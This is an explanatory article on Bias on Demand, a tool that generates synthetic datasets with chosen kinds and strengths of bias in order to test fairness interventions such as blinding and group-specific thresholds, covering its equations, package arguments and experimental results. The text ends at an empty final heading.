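# Bias on Demand: generating synthetic data with known biases to test fairness interventions

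## What Bias on Demand is for and the concepts it uses

Bias on Demand is a mathematical model and open-source Python package that generates artificial datasets with chosen kinds and amounts of bias against one group of people. It is designed to test fairness interventions, which are changes to a machine learning model or its decisions that aim to reduce an unfair gap between groups.

Tests of fairness interventions are hard to grade on real data. Suppose bank clerks are more lenient about late loan payments when the borrower is a man. The bank's files then show more defaults by women than a neutral clerk would have recorded, and they contain no neutral record for comparison. A data scientist can apply an intervention to a model trained on those files, but cannot check whether it brings the model's decisions closer to those that undistorted files would have supported.

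A generator makes the check possible because it produces both the true and the distorted values. The researcher writes rules that create each person's true values and then distort them, trains a model on the distorted values, and compares the model's decisions with the true values. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) does this in a lending experiment, where it describes the true label as "unobservable in reality". A generator can also introduce one bias at a time. Baumann gives this as the reason for building it in his doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), because real datasets often contain several intertwined biases, which makes it hard to tell what any one of them does.

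Synthetic data are drawn from a model that a researcher has written down or fitted, rather than collected from real people. A bank that wants to share records without exposing its customers can fit a statistical model to the real records and publish samples from it. Bias on Demand uses a short list of equations instead of real records, so its datasets imitate mechanisms rather than any particular bank's customers. Fairness researchers had previously relied on a handful of real benchmarks and on artificial datasets, which were often toy examples for testing a single method. Baumann and colleagues knew of no structured way to generate data with various types of bias.

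### Origin and authorship

The work began at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank. Alessandro Castelnovo, Riccardo Crupi, Nicole Inverardi, Daniele Regoli and Andrea Cosentini described an earlier version of the generator in *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator* in September 2022, and their workshop version followed in Udine at the end of the year. They generated 25 datasets, one for each combination of five patterns of historical bias (including "none") and five conditions on how the data reach the model. On each dataset, they compared an ordinary model with one that did not use the sensitive attribute and one that gave both groups positive predictions equally often. They left the effect of varying the strength of the biases for later work.

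The 2023 paper took that up, with Joachim Baumann, of the University of Zurich and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, joining Castelnovo, Crupi, Inverardi and Regoli as first author. Cosentini appears in the acknowledgements. They presented it in Chicago in June 2023 at FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The 2022 experiments had enforced a single fairness criterion, but Baumann and colleagues enforced several, measured how they affected one another, and raised each bias gradually from zero. In 2022, Baumann had worked out with Anikó Hannák and Christoph Heitz which decision rules best satisfy some of these criteria. The paper also added two worked cases, college admissions and lending.

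Two short papers from the same year introduce the tool and refer readers to the FAccT paper for details. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) presented it in *An Open-Source Toolkit to Generate Biased Datasets* at a European fairness workshop in Winterthur. They also demonstrated it at IJCAI, a large AI conference, in a paper also called *Bias On Demand*, again with Cosentini as a co-author. Baumann organises his thesis around three goals, "Measure", "Decompose" and "Fix". The FAccT paper opens the "Decompose" chapter, followed by studies of feedback loops and online advertising.

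### The parts of a lending decision

A bank that uses a model to make lending decisions starts with data on past customers. For each customer, it has *features*, such as salary and neighborhood, and a *label*, which records whether the customer repaid. A learning algorithm uses these examples to derive a formula that turns a new applicant's features into a *score*, here an estimate of the chance of repayment. The applicant's label is still unknown because the loan has not been made. A rule then converts the score into a *decision*, typically by approving everyone above a threshold such as 0.5.

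The *sensitive attribute*, A, marks which group a person belongs to, such as a gender. In Bias on Demand, A is 0 or 1, and every bias works against the group with A=1.

### Four kinds of bias in data

*Historical bias* is a real difference between groups in a feature or outcome that, on a stated moral assumption, should not exist. The FAccT paper's example is the income gap between men and women, which it attributes to long-lasting social barriers. The lower salaries in the bank's files are accurate. Labels can carry historical bias too. Castelnovo and colleagues describe a bank that trains its model on past loan officers' approval decisions instead of on whether customers repaid, so any prejudice among the officers becomes part of what the model predicts.

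*Measurement bias* enters through a proxy, a recorded substitute for something that nobody can observe directly. An IQ test is a proxy for intelligence, and if the test favours one group, the scores show a gap between groups that does not exist in their intelligence. The lenient clerks produce measurement bias in the label because their records understate women's creditworthiness relative to men's. That example comes from *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019).

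*Representation bias* means that a sample doesn't reflect the group it comes from. Having too few women in the data doesn't create a gap if those women are typical, though it can worsen an existing one. But if the few women included are mostly poor, the sample can create a gap by itself. The generator produces this second kind of bias by keeping too few members of A=1 and choosing those with the lowest values of a resource such as salary.

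*Omitted variable bias* is distortion caused by leaving out a relevant feature. Suppose the bank drops salary but keeps neighbourhood. If where people live depends on their group, the model relies more on neighbourhood, and its scores start to vary with group membership. Omission usually amplifies a dependence on group that other features already have, rather than creating a new disparity.

Historical bias affects the world that the data describe, whereas measurement bias, representation bias and omission affect only the dataset. Both kinds can still produce similar patterns in the data. For example, a biased sample of women and a real income gap both produce a correlation between gender and salary, and an analyst who has only the dataset can see the correlation but not its cause.

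### Construct, observed and potential space

Baumann and colleagues describe where a bias enters using terms from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). *Construct space* contains the qualities a decision-maker would like to base the decision on, as people actually have them. *Observed space* contains the recorded data about those qualities, and *decision space* contains the outcomes. For example, if a college wants to admit applicants with grit, or perseverance toward a goal, their actual grit belongs to construct space and their scores on a grit questionnaire belong to observed space.

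Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, add a space before these. *Potential space* contains people's innate potential, before family, schooling and money affect how it develops. They use the term "life's bias" for whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability.

Nobody can inspect construct space or potential space, so any statement about them is an assumption. Researchers call these assumptions worldviews, and three are relevant here.

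- **What you see is what you get.** The records match the people. Formally, some mapping from construct space to observed space changes the distance between any two people by at most a small amount, for which Friedler and colleagues suggest a number like 0.01.
- **We are all equal.** The groups have almost the same distribution of real qualities in construct space.
- **Equality in potential only.** The groups have the same innate potential, but their realised abilities may differ, and the records may report that difference correctly.

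The first two are compatible in principle, since one is about the records and the other is about the people. They conflict when the records show a sizeable gap between groups, because anyone who believes the groups are really equal must then attribute the gap to how the data were recorded.

Friedler and colleagues treated equality in potential as part of "we are all equal", because the mathematics of their argument is the same either way. The distinction matters for testing interventions, because erasing a gap between groups corrects an error if only the test is skewed, but overrides a difference that affects the outcome if the groups differ in real skill.

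### One gap in SAT scores, three readings

Suppose that applicants from group A=1 score 100 points lower on average than others on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Binns uses a gap of this size, and Baumann and colleagues base their admissions example on his. They assume that both groups would have the same skills without bias, and then consider two possibilities.

If the SAT measures skills accurately, the groups' skills do differ, and the cause is something earlier, such as which families could pay for test preparation. The gap is then historical bias, and the matching worldview is equality in potential only. If the SAT mismeasures the skills of group A=1, the gap is measurement bias, and "we are all equal" can be true. Friedler and colleagues cite some evidence for this second reading, from research in which the verbal questions functioned differently for African-American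 test-takers.

Binns also imagines an admissions board that rejects the starting assumption and attributes the gap to personal choice, such as how much time applicants spend on their applications. This board takes the scores at face value and finds no bias to correct. The SAT scores are identical in all three cases, so analyzing them alone cannot show which reading is right.

The step from equal potential to historical bias is open to dispute. Baumann and colleagues reason that if groups start with equal potential, a later difference in ability must come from unfair treatment. Hertweck and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and point to the view that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and leads to a gap in ability. On that view, a gap can arise from equal potential, be measured accurately by the test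 and still not count as bias. Someone who adds "historical bias" to a generated dataset is therefore taking a moral position as well as setting a number.

### Fairness criteria on a table of counts

Take 100 invented loan applicants from each group. In group A=0, 60 would repay; in group A=1, 40 would.

| | A=0 | A=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, would default | 8 | 12 |
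| Refused, would repay | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, would default | 32 | 48 |

A real bank could not fill in the two lower rows, because it never learns what refused applicants would have done. A generator assigns every applicant a label, so it can fill in all four. Each of the following criteria requires one rate to be equal in both groups.

| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | A=0 | A=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
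| Demographic parity | Approved, among all applicants | 56% | 44% |
| True positive rate parity | Approved, among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate parity | Approved, among those who would default | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value parity | Would repay, among the approved | 86% | 73% |
| False omission rate parity | Would repay, among the refused | 27% | 14% |

These decisions satisfy parity of true and false positive rates because applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group, and so do applicants who would default. The decisions fail the other three criteria. Demographic parity is the only one of the five that does not use the label, which matters when the label is a biased proxy.

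When the groups' repayment rates differ, as they do here, the criteria generally cannot all hold at once. Hertweck and colleagues summarise theorems showing that, except in highly constrained cases, a decision-maker can satisfy only one of three families of criteria: equal approval rates, equal error rates given the label, or equal predictive values given the decision.

Choosing among fairness criteria has to draw on a worldview. Binns pairs demographic parity with the belief that a gap between groups reflects unjust structures. He pairs equal calibration, under which a given score means the same chance of repayment in both groups, with the belief that the gap reflects personal choice. Hertweck and colleagues argue against making the first pairing a rule. They give two counterexamples to the claim that demographic parity is right exactly when groups have equal potential and injustice has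 made their abilities differ.

### Blinding and post-processing

*Blinding*, which the FAccT paper calls "fairness through unawareness", withholds the sensitive attribute from the model during training and prediction. Two applicants who differ only in gender then receive the same score. Blinding does not aim at any of the five criteria above, and the remaining features may still reveal the group. For example, if women in the data earn less, salary carries information about gender.

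*Post-processing* changes how a trained model's scores become decisions without changing the model itself, usually by setting a separate threshold for each group. For example, a bank might approve men who score above 0.50 and women who score above 0.45, choosing the thresholds so that approval rates match. The method needs the model's scores and each applicant's group membership, which blinding withholds. Baumann and colleagues chose post-processing because it works with any kind of model, whereas a method that builds a fairness constraint into training works only with a particular kind.

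Earlier researchers had proved that group-specific thresholds are the best available rule for demographic parity and for parity of true or false positive rates. Parity of positive predictive values or false omission rates can instead require approving the members of one group who score below a cut-off and refusing those above it. This happens when a decision-maker who wants the highest overall return does better by refusing the strongest applicants of the smaller group so as to approve the strongest of the larger one.

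## Specifying the biases and generating a dataset

Bias on Demand generates each person's true values first and the recorded values second. Baumann and colleagues define the procedure in eight equations, shown here in plain notation:

```
A   = 1 with probability p_A, otherwise 0
R   = N_R − β_h^R · A
Q   = number of successes in K tries, each with chance p_Q
      p_Q = sigmoid(β_h^Q · A − α_RQ · R)
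S   = α_R · R − α_Q · Q − β_h^Y · A + N_S
Y   = 1 if S > mean(P_S), otherwise 0

P_R = R − β_m^R · A + N_PR
P_S = S − β_m^Y · A + N_PS
P_Y = 1 if P_S > mean(P_S), otherwise 0
```

Each N is an independent random draw that makes people differ from one another. Each α sets an ordinary relationship between variables. Each β sets the strength of one bias. The letter h stands for historical bias and m for measurement bias, and the superscript names the affected variable. Every β multiplies A, so it has no direct effect on anyone with A=0.

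### The true values

The first equation assigns each person to a group at random. The second produces the resource feature R, which represents salary in a lending example. R starts as a draw from a gamma distribution, which gives only positive values, many small and a few large, much like incomes. Historical bias on R then subtracts the same amount from the R of every member of group A=1. The later equations use the lowered R, so the bias reduces people's actual resources.

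Q, the secondary feature, is a whole number from 0 to K and can represent a zone of a city. The sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^−x), turns any number into a probability and returns 0.5 at zero. A positive `α_RQ` makes people with a high R more likely to live in low-numbered zones. Historical bias on Q makes members of the group A=1 more likely to live in high-numbered zones, which lower their score in the next equation. The effect of this bias is limited because K is the highest zone.

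S is a hidden score that the generator uses only to produce a yes-or-no label. It rises with R, falls with Q and includes random noise, `N_S`. Historical bias on Y lowers S directly for group A=1, so two people with the same salary and neighbourhood can differ in their chance of repaying a loan because of their group. The label Y is 1 for anyone whose S exceeds the average of `P_S`, the recorded version of the score.

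### The recorded values

The last three equations produce the proxies. For measurement bias on R, the dataset contains `P_R` instead of R, while the labels still depend on R itself. A woman's repayment then depends on her real salary, but the model receives a lower figure. For measurement bias on Y, the generator lowers the score of group A=1 and derives the recorded label `P_Y` from the result. The researcher trains the model on `P_Y` and uses Y to evaluate its decisions.

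Both proxies also add random noise for both groups, so replacing R with `P_R` makes the salary column less informative about everyone, even without any bias.

Baumann and colleagues present these equations as one possible formalisation. Each β on R or Y shifts the whole group by a constant, but historical bias could take other forms, such as widening the spread of salaries within a group without changing the average.

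### Removing people or a feature

The two remaining biases remove something from the dataset without changing anyone's values. The parameter `p_u` sets the size of group A=1 as a proportion of group A=0. If each group starts with 50,000 people, `p_u` = 0.2 leaves 10,000 in A=1.

The generator can keep these people at random or, for representation bias, keep those with the lowest R. With the settings below, keeping the poorest fifth leaves nobody in group A=1 with an R above about 2.5, although the average before removal was 6.

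A user can create omitted variable bias just by dropping R, or its proxy, from the model's features. They can make neighbourhood depend on the group as well, as in the earlier bank example, by setting historical bias on Q above zero.

### The fixed settings and the scale of β

For their experiments, Baumann and colleagues generated datasets of 100,000 synthetic people each, using two-thirds to train the model and one-third to test it. They varied the bias parameters and fixed the rest. The paper's supplement, reprinted in Baumann's thesis, lists the fixed values.

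| Parameter | Role | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `p_A` | Probability of belonging to A=1 | 0.5 |
| `k_R`, `θ_R` | Shape and scale of the gamma distribution for R | 2, 3 |
| `K` | Highest value of Q | 3 |
| `α_RQ` | Effect of R on Q | 0 |
| `α_R` | Weight of R in the score | 1 |
| `α_Q` | Weight of Q in the score | 2 |
| `σ_S` | Standard deviation of the noise in S | 2 |
| `σ_PR`, `σ_PS` | Standard deviation of the noise in each proxy | 2, 2 |

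The tested values of β run from 0 to 9. They have no unit, so their size can be judged only against the spread of the variables. Without bias, R has an average of 6 (shape times scale) and a standard deviation of about 4.2, while S has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 5. A historical bias of 3 on R therefore removes half the average resource. At 9, about 80% of group A=1 have a negative R, which can no longer be read as a salary.

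### One applicant worked by hand

Suppose a loan applicant from group A=1 has R = 6, lives in zone 1 (Q = 1), and has noise terms that are all zero. Her score without bias is 6 − 2×1 = 4. The average Q is 1.5, so the average score in the population is 6 − 2×1.5 = 3. This average is the threshold, and her score is above it, so her label is 1, which means she repays.

We now add one bias at a time, each with β=3. When a bias lowers the recorded score by 3 for half the population, the threshold falls by 1.5.

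| Bias added | True R | Recorded R | True score | Recorded score | Threshold | True label | Recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Historical, on R | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Historical, on Y | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Measurement, on R | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Measurement, on Y | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

An applicant from group A=0 with the same draws has an R of 6, a score of 4 and a label of 1 in every row, and the recorded values match the true ones.

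Historical bias on R and measurement bias on R both result in a salary of 3 in the bank's files. Under historical bias the applicant really is poorer and defaults, while under measurement bias she repays. Historical bias on Y leads to the same default as historical bias on R, because R has a weight of 1 and a loss of 3 in either R or Y lowers the score by 3. Of these two, only the bias on R changes the recorded salary.

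### Two label biases that produce nearly the same records

In the worked example, historical and measurement bias on Y both give the applicant a recorded label of 0 and leave her features unchanged. Across the whole dataset, both biases subtract β from the score of group A=1 and lower the threshold by half of β. The recorded labels differ only because measurement bias adds the proxy's noise. If that noise were zero, the two datasets would follow the same distribution.

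The fixed settings imply the following shares of positive labels at β=3:

| | A=0 | A=1 |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias on Y: recorded label | 58% | 33% |
| Historical bias on Y: true label | 58% | 33% |
| Measurement bias on Y: recorded label | 58% | 35% |
| Measurement bias on Y: true label | 58% | 58% |

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) also noticed this and merged the two parameters into one when they adapted the generator in *ProbLog4Fairness*. Merging them makes sense for producing records, but a test also needs a true label to compare predictions with. The researcher's choice of parameter determines whether a model that approves group A=1 less often can be predicting repayment correctly, as under historical bias, or is repeating an error in the records, as under measurement bias.

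### The threshold moves with the bias

In this generator, measurement bias on Y changes the true labels, when it should distort only the recorded data. This happens because the threshold for Y is the average of the *recorded* score. As the bias rises, that average falls and more people in both groups pass the threshold. With the fixed settings, the share of people who truly repay is about 45% at β=0, 58% at β=3 and 83% at β=9.

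In the 2022 version, measurement bias left the true labels unchanged because Castelnovo and colleagues used the average of the true score as the threshold for both labels. They also drew R from a normal distribution instead of a gamma distribution. Baumann and colleagues explain that the new threshold prevents either group from having mostly positive or mostly negative labels. Under the old threshold, strong measurement bias would leave few positive recorded labels in group A=1 but would not change those in group A=0.

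The new rule makes it harder to compare results across values of β. A bank that approved everybody would be correct for 45% of applicants at β=0 and 83% at β=9, using the same method. Comparing two interventions at the same β avoids the problem. A plot of accuracy against β should also show the share of positive true labels.

### Generating data with the package

The generator is available as a Python package, which `pip install biasondemand` installs. It requires Python 3.7 or later. The following call requests 100,000 people with measurement bias of 3 on the label:

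```python
import biasondemand

biasondemand.generate_dataset(
    path='label_bias_3', dim=100000,
    l_m_y=3, l_q=2, l_r_q=0, sy=2)
```

The package saves the result in a folder called `datasets/label_bias_3/`. A command-line version accepts the same options. The argument names begin with "l" for lambda, where the paper uses β and α, so a user has to translate between the two:

| What it controls | Paper | Argument |
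|---|---|---|
| Historical bias on R | `β_h^R` | `l_h_r` |
| Historical bias on Q | `β_h^Q` | `l_h_q` |
| Historical bias on Y | `β_h^Y` | `l_y` |
| Measurement bias on R | `β_m^R` | `l_m` |
| Measurement bias on Y | `β_m^Y` | `l_m_y` |
| Size of group A=1 relative to A=0 | `p_u` | `p_u` |
| Whether to undersample by R | none | `l_r` (true or false) |
| Whether to drop R or its proxy | none | `l_o` (true or false) |
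| Weight of Q in the score | `α_Q` | `l_q` |
| Effect of R on Q | `α_RQ` | `l_r_q` |
| Noise in the score | `σ_S` | `sy` |

Users can easily confuse `l_m`, which biases the resource, with `l_m_y`, which biases the label. Baumann and colleagues warn in the package documentation that `p_u` works in the opposite direction from the other parameters, since smaller values remove more people and create more bias. The documentation calls `p_u` a percentage, but the paper defines it as a proportion, and the experiments use values such as 0.8 and 0.025.

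The package replaces R with its proxy whenever `l_m`, which sets the measurement bias on R, is not zero. If the proxy's noise follows the paper's equation, raising `l_m` from 0 to 0.1 introduces all of that noise along with a very small bias. A dataset with `l_m=0.1` is then a better baseline for stronger measurement bias than one with `l_m=0`.

One option, `l_y_b`, has no counterpart in the eight equations. It lowers the labels of people in group A=1 who have a *high* R, so that being well off helps them less than it helps others. The documentation calls this "interaction proxy bias" but describes it as a form of historical bias. This option differs from the non-linear measurement bias in the paper's supplement, which works against members of A=1 with a *low* R.

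The documentation lists the arguments without their default values, so it is safest to set `l_q`, `l_r_q` and `sy` explicitly, as in the call above. None of the listed arguments controls the group proportions, the distribution of R, its weight in the score, the number of zones or the noise in the proxies, so changing any of those means editing the code.

The code is in two GitHub repositories. The package is under Joachim Baumann's account, `joebaumann`. The experiments are under `rcrupiISP`, in *BiasOnDemand* by Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, which includes a script, `plots.py`, that generates the scenarios and draws the charts. This second repository requires Python 3.8.10 or later. The package file is version 0.1.0, and DepScope's *A Python package that generates synthetic datasets with different types of bias*, a package tracker entry, dates the last update to 10 May 2023, a month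 before the FAccT conference. The Creative Commons licence on the toolkit's workshop paper covers only the paper, so anyone who wants to redistribute the code should check the repositories for a licence.

### Contradictions in the supplement

Anyone reproducing the published datasets will find three different accounts of the weight of Q. The supplement's list of fixed values gives 2. Its discussion of historical bias on Q attributes a result to Q having a smaller weight than R, whose weight is 1. The equations for the non-linear experiment subtract Q once, which makes its weight 1.

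The applicant in the worked example gets the same labels either way. With a weight of 1, her score of 5 is above the threshold of 4.5, and a loss of 3 lowers it to 2, which is below the threshold of 3. But the results of experiments with historical bias on Q depend heavily on the weight, because it determines how much each zone lowers the score. Users who report these results should state the value of `l_q`.

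The supplement also contains two smaller mistakes that could mislead readers. It describes K as the number of categories of Q, but the equations produce K+1 categories, so K=3 gives four zones. It also states that the approval rate of group A=1 falls as `p_u` rises under representation bias. By the paper's own definition, the rate should rise, because raising `p_u` brings back members with a higher R.

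### Checks on the output

A quick check of the generated files before training a model can catch a wrong argument or an unexpected default. The expected figures below assume the fixed settings listed earlier.

- **Start with no bias.** Both groups should have an average R near 6, an average Q near 1.5 and positive labels for about 45% of people. If the weight of Q is 1 instead of 2, the share is about 44%, so the labels alone will not settle which weight the code used.
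- **Add one bias and compare the groups.** With `l_h_r=3`, the average R of group A=1 should be about 3 lower and its labels should be worse. With `l_m=3`, the recorded R should show the same gap but the labels should show none.
- **Identify the true label.** Under measurement bias on Y, the true label should be equally common in both groups and the recorded one should not. Training on the wrong column removes the bias that the test is about.
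- **Count the people in each group after undersampling.** In the experiments with random undersampling, `p_u` starts at 0.01, which leaves about 500 members of A=1, and ends at 0.00009, which leaves four or five.
- **Make sure that R is still there.** The argument `thr_supp` discards features that correlate too strongly with "s", which the documentation does not define. If it means the hidden score, R has a correlation of 0.85 with it even without bias. If it means the sensitive attribute, historical bias of 9 on R produces a correlation of about −0.73.
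- **Generate the dataset several times.** With the 1,000 rows used in the documentation's examples, chance alone often produces a gap of 3 percentage points between the groups' shares of positive labels. With 100,000 rows, the typical gap is about 0.3 points.

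## Testing a fairness intervention on the generated data

To test each intervention with Bias on Demand, Baumann and colleagues generate a dataset with one kind of bias at one strength, train a model on two-thirds of it, apply the intervention and measure the resulting decisions on the remaining third. For most biases they repeat this at 13 values of β, which shows how each intervention performs as the bias grows.

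Their model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no splits on the features. Any other classifier that learns from labelled examples would do. They compare three approaches:

- **No mitigation.** The model uses every available feature, including A.
- **Blinding.** The same kind of model trains and predicts without A.
- **Post-processing.** The unblinded model's scores become decisions that satisfy demographic parity or true positive rate parity. The supplement, which Baumann reprints in his thesis, adds parity of false positive rates, positive predictive values and false omission rates, as well as separation, which requires equal true and false positive rates together.

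For each approach, Bias on Demand reports accuracy (the share of decisions that match the label), each group's approval rate, and the gap between groups on each of the five fairness criteria. Users who rerun the experiments with `plots.py` can save time by editing its `bias_plots` function to include only the scenarios they need.

### Which label to score against

The most important choice is whether to score decisions against the true label or the recorded one. The two labels differ only when there is measurement bias on Y. In that case, Baumann and colleagues train the model and fit the post-processing on the recorded label, as a real bank would have to, but score the decisions against the true label.

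Consider a simplified example with 100 men and 100 women at β=3 and no noise in the proxy. In each group 58 people would repay, but the records list 58 men and only 33 women as good payers. If a model reproduces the records perfectly, the bank can either follow the model or lower the threshold for women until it approves 58 of them as well.

| Decisions | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels | Women approved, among those who would repay |
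|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the records (58 men, 33 women) | 100% | 87.5% | 57% |
| Equal approval rates (58 men, 58 women) | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The first policy is perfectly accurate on the recorded labels and satisfies every criterion except demographic parity, but the true labels show that it turns away 25 creditworthy women and no creditworthy men. Anyone who scores an intervention on the recorded labels will therefore prefer the worse policy. Scoring on both sets of labels is useful because the difference shows how misleading an audit of the bank's own files would be.

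### The control without bias

With every bias set to zero, the model has the same results in both groups:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.86 |
| Approval rate | 0.43 |
| True positive rate | 0.82 |
| False positive rate | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.86 |
| False omission rate | 0.14 |

About 45 of every 100 applicants would repay. The model approves 37 of these, along with 6 who would default. Most of its errors come from random noise in the hidden score. The features carry no information about this noise, so an accuracy of 0.86 is close to the best any model could do here. A user whose control run differs much from these figures should check the settings before adding a bias.

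### Biased features: college admissions

Suppose first that the gap in SAT scores reflects a real difference in skill, which is historical bias on R. The unmitigated model then violates every criterion, by an amount that grows in proportion to β. Blinding changes nothing, which Baumann and colleagues explain by noting that R already carries the information about group membership. The equations give a more direct reason. Once R and Q are known, A has no further influence on the label, so it adds little to the model's predictions even without blinding.

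Demographic parity equalises admission rates, but accuracy falls as the bias grows, and the gaps in true positive rate, positive predictive value and false omission rate widen. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. At β=3 the fixed settings give 58% positive labels in group A=0 and 33% in A=1, so even a perfect predictor would have to misclassify at least 12.5% of people to admit both groups at the same rate. The other criteria do not lower overall accuracy in this experiment, but they narrow some gaps between the groups and widen others. For example, true positive rate parity brings admission rates and false positive rates closer together but widens the gaps in positive predictive value and false omission rate.

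When skills are equal but the test understates those of group A=1, which is measurement bias on R, the unmitigated model is slightly less accurate but no more unfair. The model takes A as an input, so it can learn that a recorded 3 in group A=1 predicts the same success as a recorded 6 in group A=0, and correct for the difference. Accuracy still falls because the model cannot remove the proxy's random noise.

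Blinding removes that correction. A recorded 3 could belong to a weak applicant from A=0 or a stronger one from A=1, and the model must now give both the same score, which is too high for the first and too low for the second. Accuracy falls further, and blinding, which is meant to prevent discrimination, introduces gaps on all five criteria.

A college with trustworthy outcome data could tell these two cases apart. Under historical bias, students with the same recorded score do equally well regardless of group, while under measurement bias, members of A=1 do better than their scores predict.

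### Biased labels: lending

In the lending example the bank's records show women repaying less often than men, while salary and neighbourhood do not differ between them.

If the difference in repayment is real, this is historical bias on Y. Most results resemble those for historical bias on R, including the drawback of demographic parity, but blinding now equalises approval rates. A woman's lower chance of repayment depends directly on A, and neither of the remaining features is related to A, so a blinded model cannot reproduce the gap. (The published paper contrasts "historically biased features" with "historically biased features" here; the second phrase must refer to labels.) Blinding also lowers accuracy, because A helps to predict repayment in this scenario.

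Records that understate women's creditworthiness have measurement bias on Y. The model's scores still predict the record accurately. Among women with a score of 0.6, about 60% have a positive record, but more than 60% would repay. As β rises, accuracy on the true label falls steadily and the gap between the groups widens.

Post-processing to true positive rate parity, or to any other criterion that uses the label, fails here because it equalises error rates measured against the recorded labels, which wrongly class some creditworthy women as bad payers. Baumann and colleagues warn that a user would judge such a model fair and accurate "when it is not".

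Blinding and demographic parity both close the gaps on every criterion, and neither needs the label to define fairness. Blinding works because salary and neighbourhood are unrelated to gender. Demographic parity works because the bias lowers every woman's score by the same amount, so the ranking among women stays the same apart from noise. A lower threshold for women then selects those whose scores the bias had pushed below the original threshold.

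However, closing the gap does not make the decisions correct. The equations imply that at β=3 the unmitigated model's cut-off is correct for men and too high for women. They also imply that a blinded model would use a cut-off halfway between the two and approve about 43% of each group, as in the control, although 58% of each would repay. Women gain and men lose from blinding, but both groups face a stricter standard than their true repayment justifies.

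### A bias that depends on salary

The success of demographic parity depends on that uniform shift. The supplement tests a version without it, in which bank clerks are stricter with low-salary women than with men and more lenient with high-salary women. A woman's recorded score falls by β if her salary is below the median and rises by β otherwise.

Demographic parity still equalises approval rates but has little effect on the other gaps. The records are now wrong in favour of some women who would default and against others who would repay. Changing the single threshold for women makes approval easier or harder for all of them, so it cannot correct both errors. Baumann and colleagues therefore call the full success of demographic parity in the main experiment an artefact of how they implemented the bias. Criteria that use the recorded label fail again.

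Blinding still closes every gap, because R and Q remain unrelated to A. But the distorted records are still in the training data. A blinded model learns from men's and women's labels together, so the rule it applies to everyone reflects part of the clerks' harshness toward low-salary women.

### Other biases and combinations

Historical bias on Q produces less unfairness than historical bias on R, and the gaps stop growing at about β=4, when nearly everyone in group A=1 lives in the highest-numbered zone. With a weight of 2 on Q, this lowers the group's average score by about 3, as much as β=3 does on R. The same β can therefore cause very different amounts of harm on different variables. Enforcing demographic parity reduces accuracy only slightly here.

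Randomly undersampling group A=1 has no effect on accuracy or fairness until almost none of the group is left, because the model applies the same rule to both groups and can learn it from A=0.

**Undersampling by R** creates large gaps in approval and true positive rates. Results become unstable once `p_u` drops below 0.1. The test data come from the same undersampled dataset, so the experiment measures how the model treats the people who remain, who really are poorer. To find out how the model would treat the whole group, a user would need to generate a second dataset with `p_u=1` and test on that.

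**Omitting R** lowers accuracy but creates no gap unless another bias is present.

Baumann and colleagues also combined historical and measurement bias at equal strength, once on R and once on Y, and the effects added up. They found these results harder to interpret and left the interaction of several biases to further research.

### The 25 datasets of 2022

The 2023 results appear mostly as curves, but Castelnovo and colleagues published exact figures for their earlier experiments. All three of their models (ordinary, blinded and equalised) were random forests. They equalised approval rates by post-processing with Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit. They also scored decisions against the true label. The table gives accuracy, then the gap in approval rates in percentage points.

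| Bias | Ordinary | Blinded | Equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 / 0.1 | 86.4 / 0.1 | 86.4 / 0.0 |
| Historical, on R | 86.7 / 12.6 | 86.6 / 12.9 | 85.5 / 0.0 |
| Historical, on Y | 86.5 / 11.2 | 85.5 / 0.1 | 85.5 / 0.0 |
| Historical, on R and Y | 86.9 / 25.1 | 86.0 / 13.1 | 83.1 / 0.1 |
| Measurement, on R | 81.2 / 0.8 | 81.1 / 7.4 | 81.2 / 0.5 |
| Measurement, on Y | 83.3 / 11.2 | 84.5 / 0.1 | 84.3 / 0.0 |

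The four main cases come out as they did in 2023, even though R has a different distribution and the true label uses a different threshold. Accuracy is also a poor guide to fairness in these results. Under measurement bias on R, blinding lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a point but creates a gap of more than 7 points in approval rates. With historical bias on both R and Y, blinding removes the part of the gap that comes directly from A, which is roughly half, and leaves the part that comes through R.

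In one combined scenario, group A=1 has a disadvantage in R and an offsetting difference in Q, so the two groups repay at almost the same rate. If the bank drops R, the gap is 9.8 points for the ordinary model and 27.1 for the blinded one. Without R, nothing offsets the difference in Q, and the blinded model cannot use A to correct for it. Omitting R also does far more harm when combined with historical bias on R than it does alone. It raises the ordinary model's gap from 12.6 to 36.7 points, compared with 1.2 when omission is the only bias.

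When historical and measurement bias both affect Y, the ordinary model's gap is 23.1 points, which combines a real difference in repayment with an error in the records. Enforcing demographic parity removes the whole gap and lowers accuracy from 84.3% to 83.9%. None of the three models can remove the error while keeping the real difference.

Small differences in these figures mean little because Castelnovo and colleagues left averaging over many simulations to future work. Two of their table's entries for the gap in the true labels also look like misprints. The table gives 5 points for historical bias on R and 7 for bias on both R and Y, but 12 for bias on Y alone.

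### What fairness costs in accuracy

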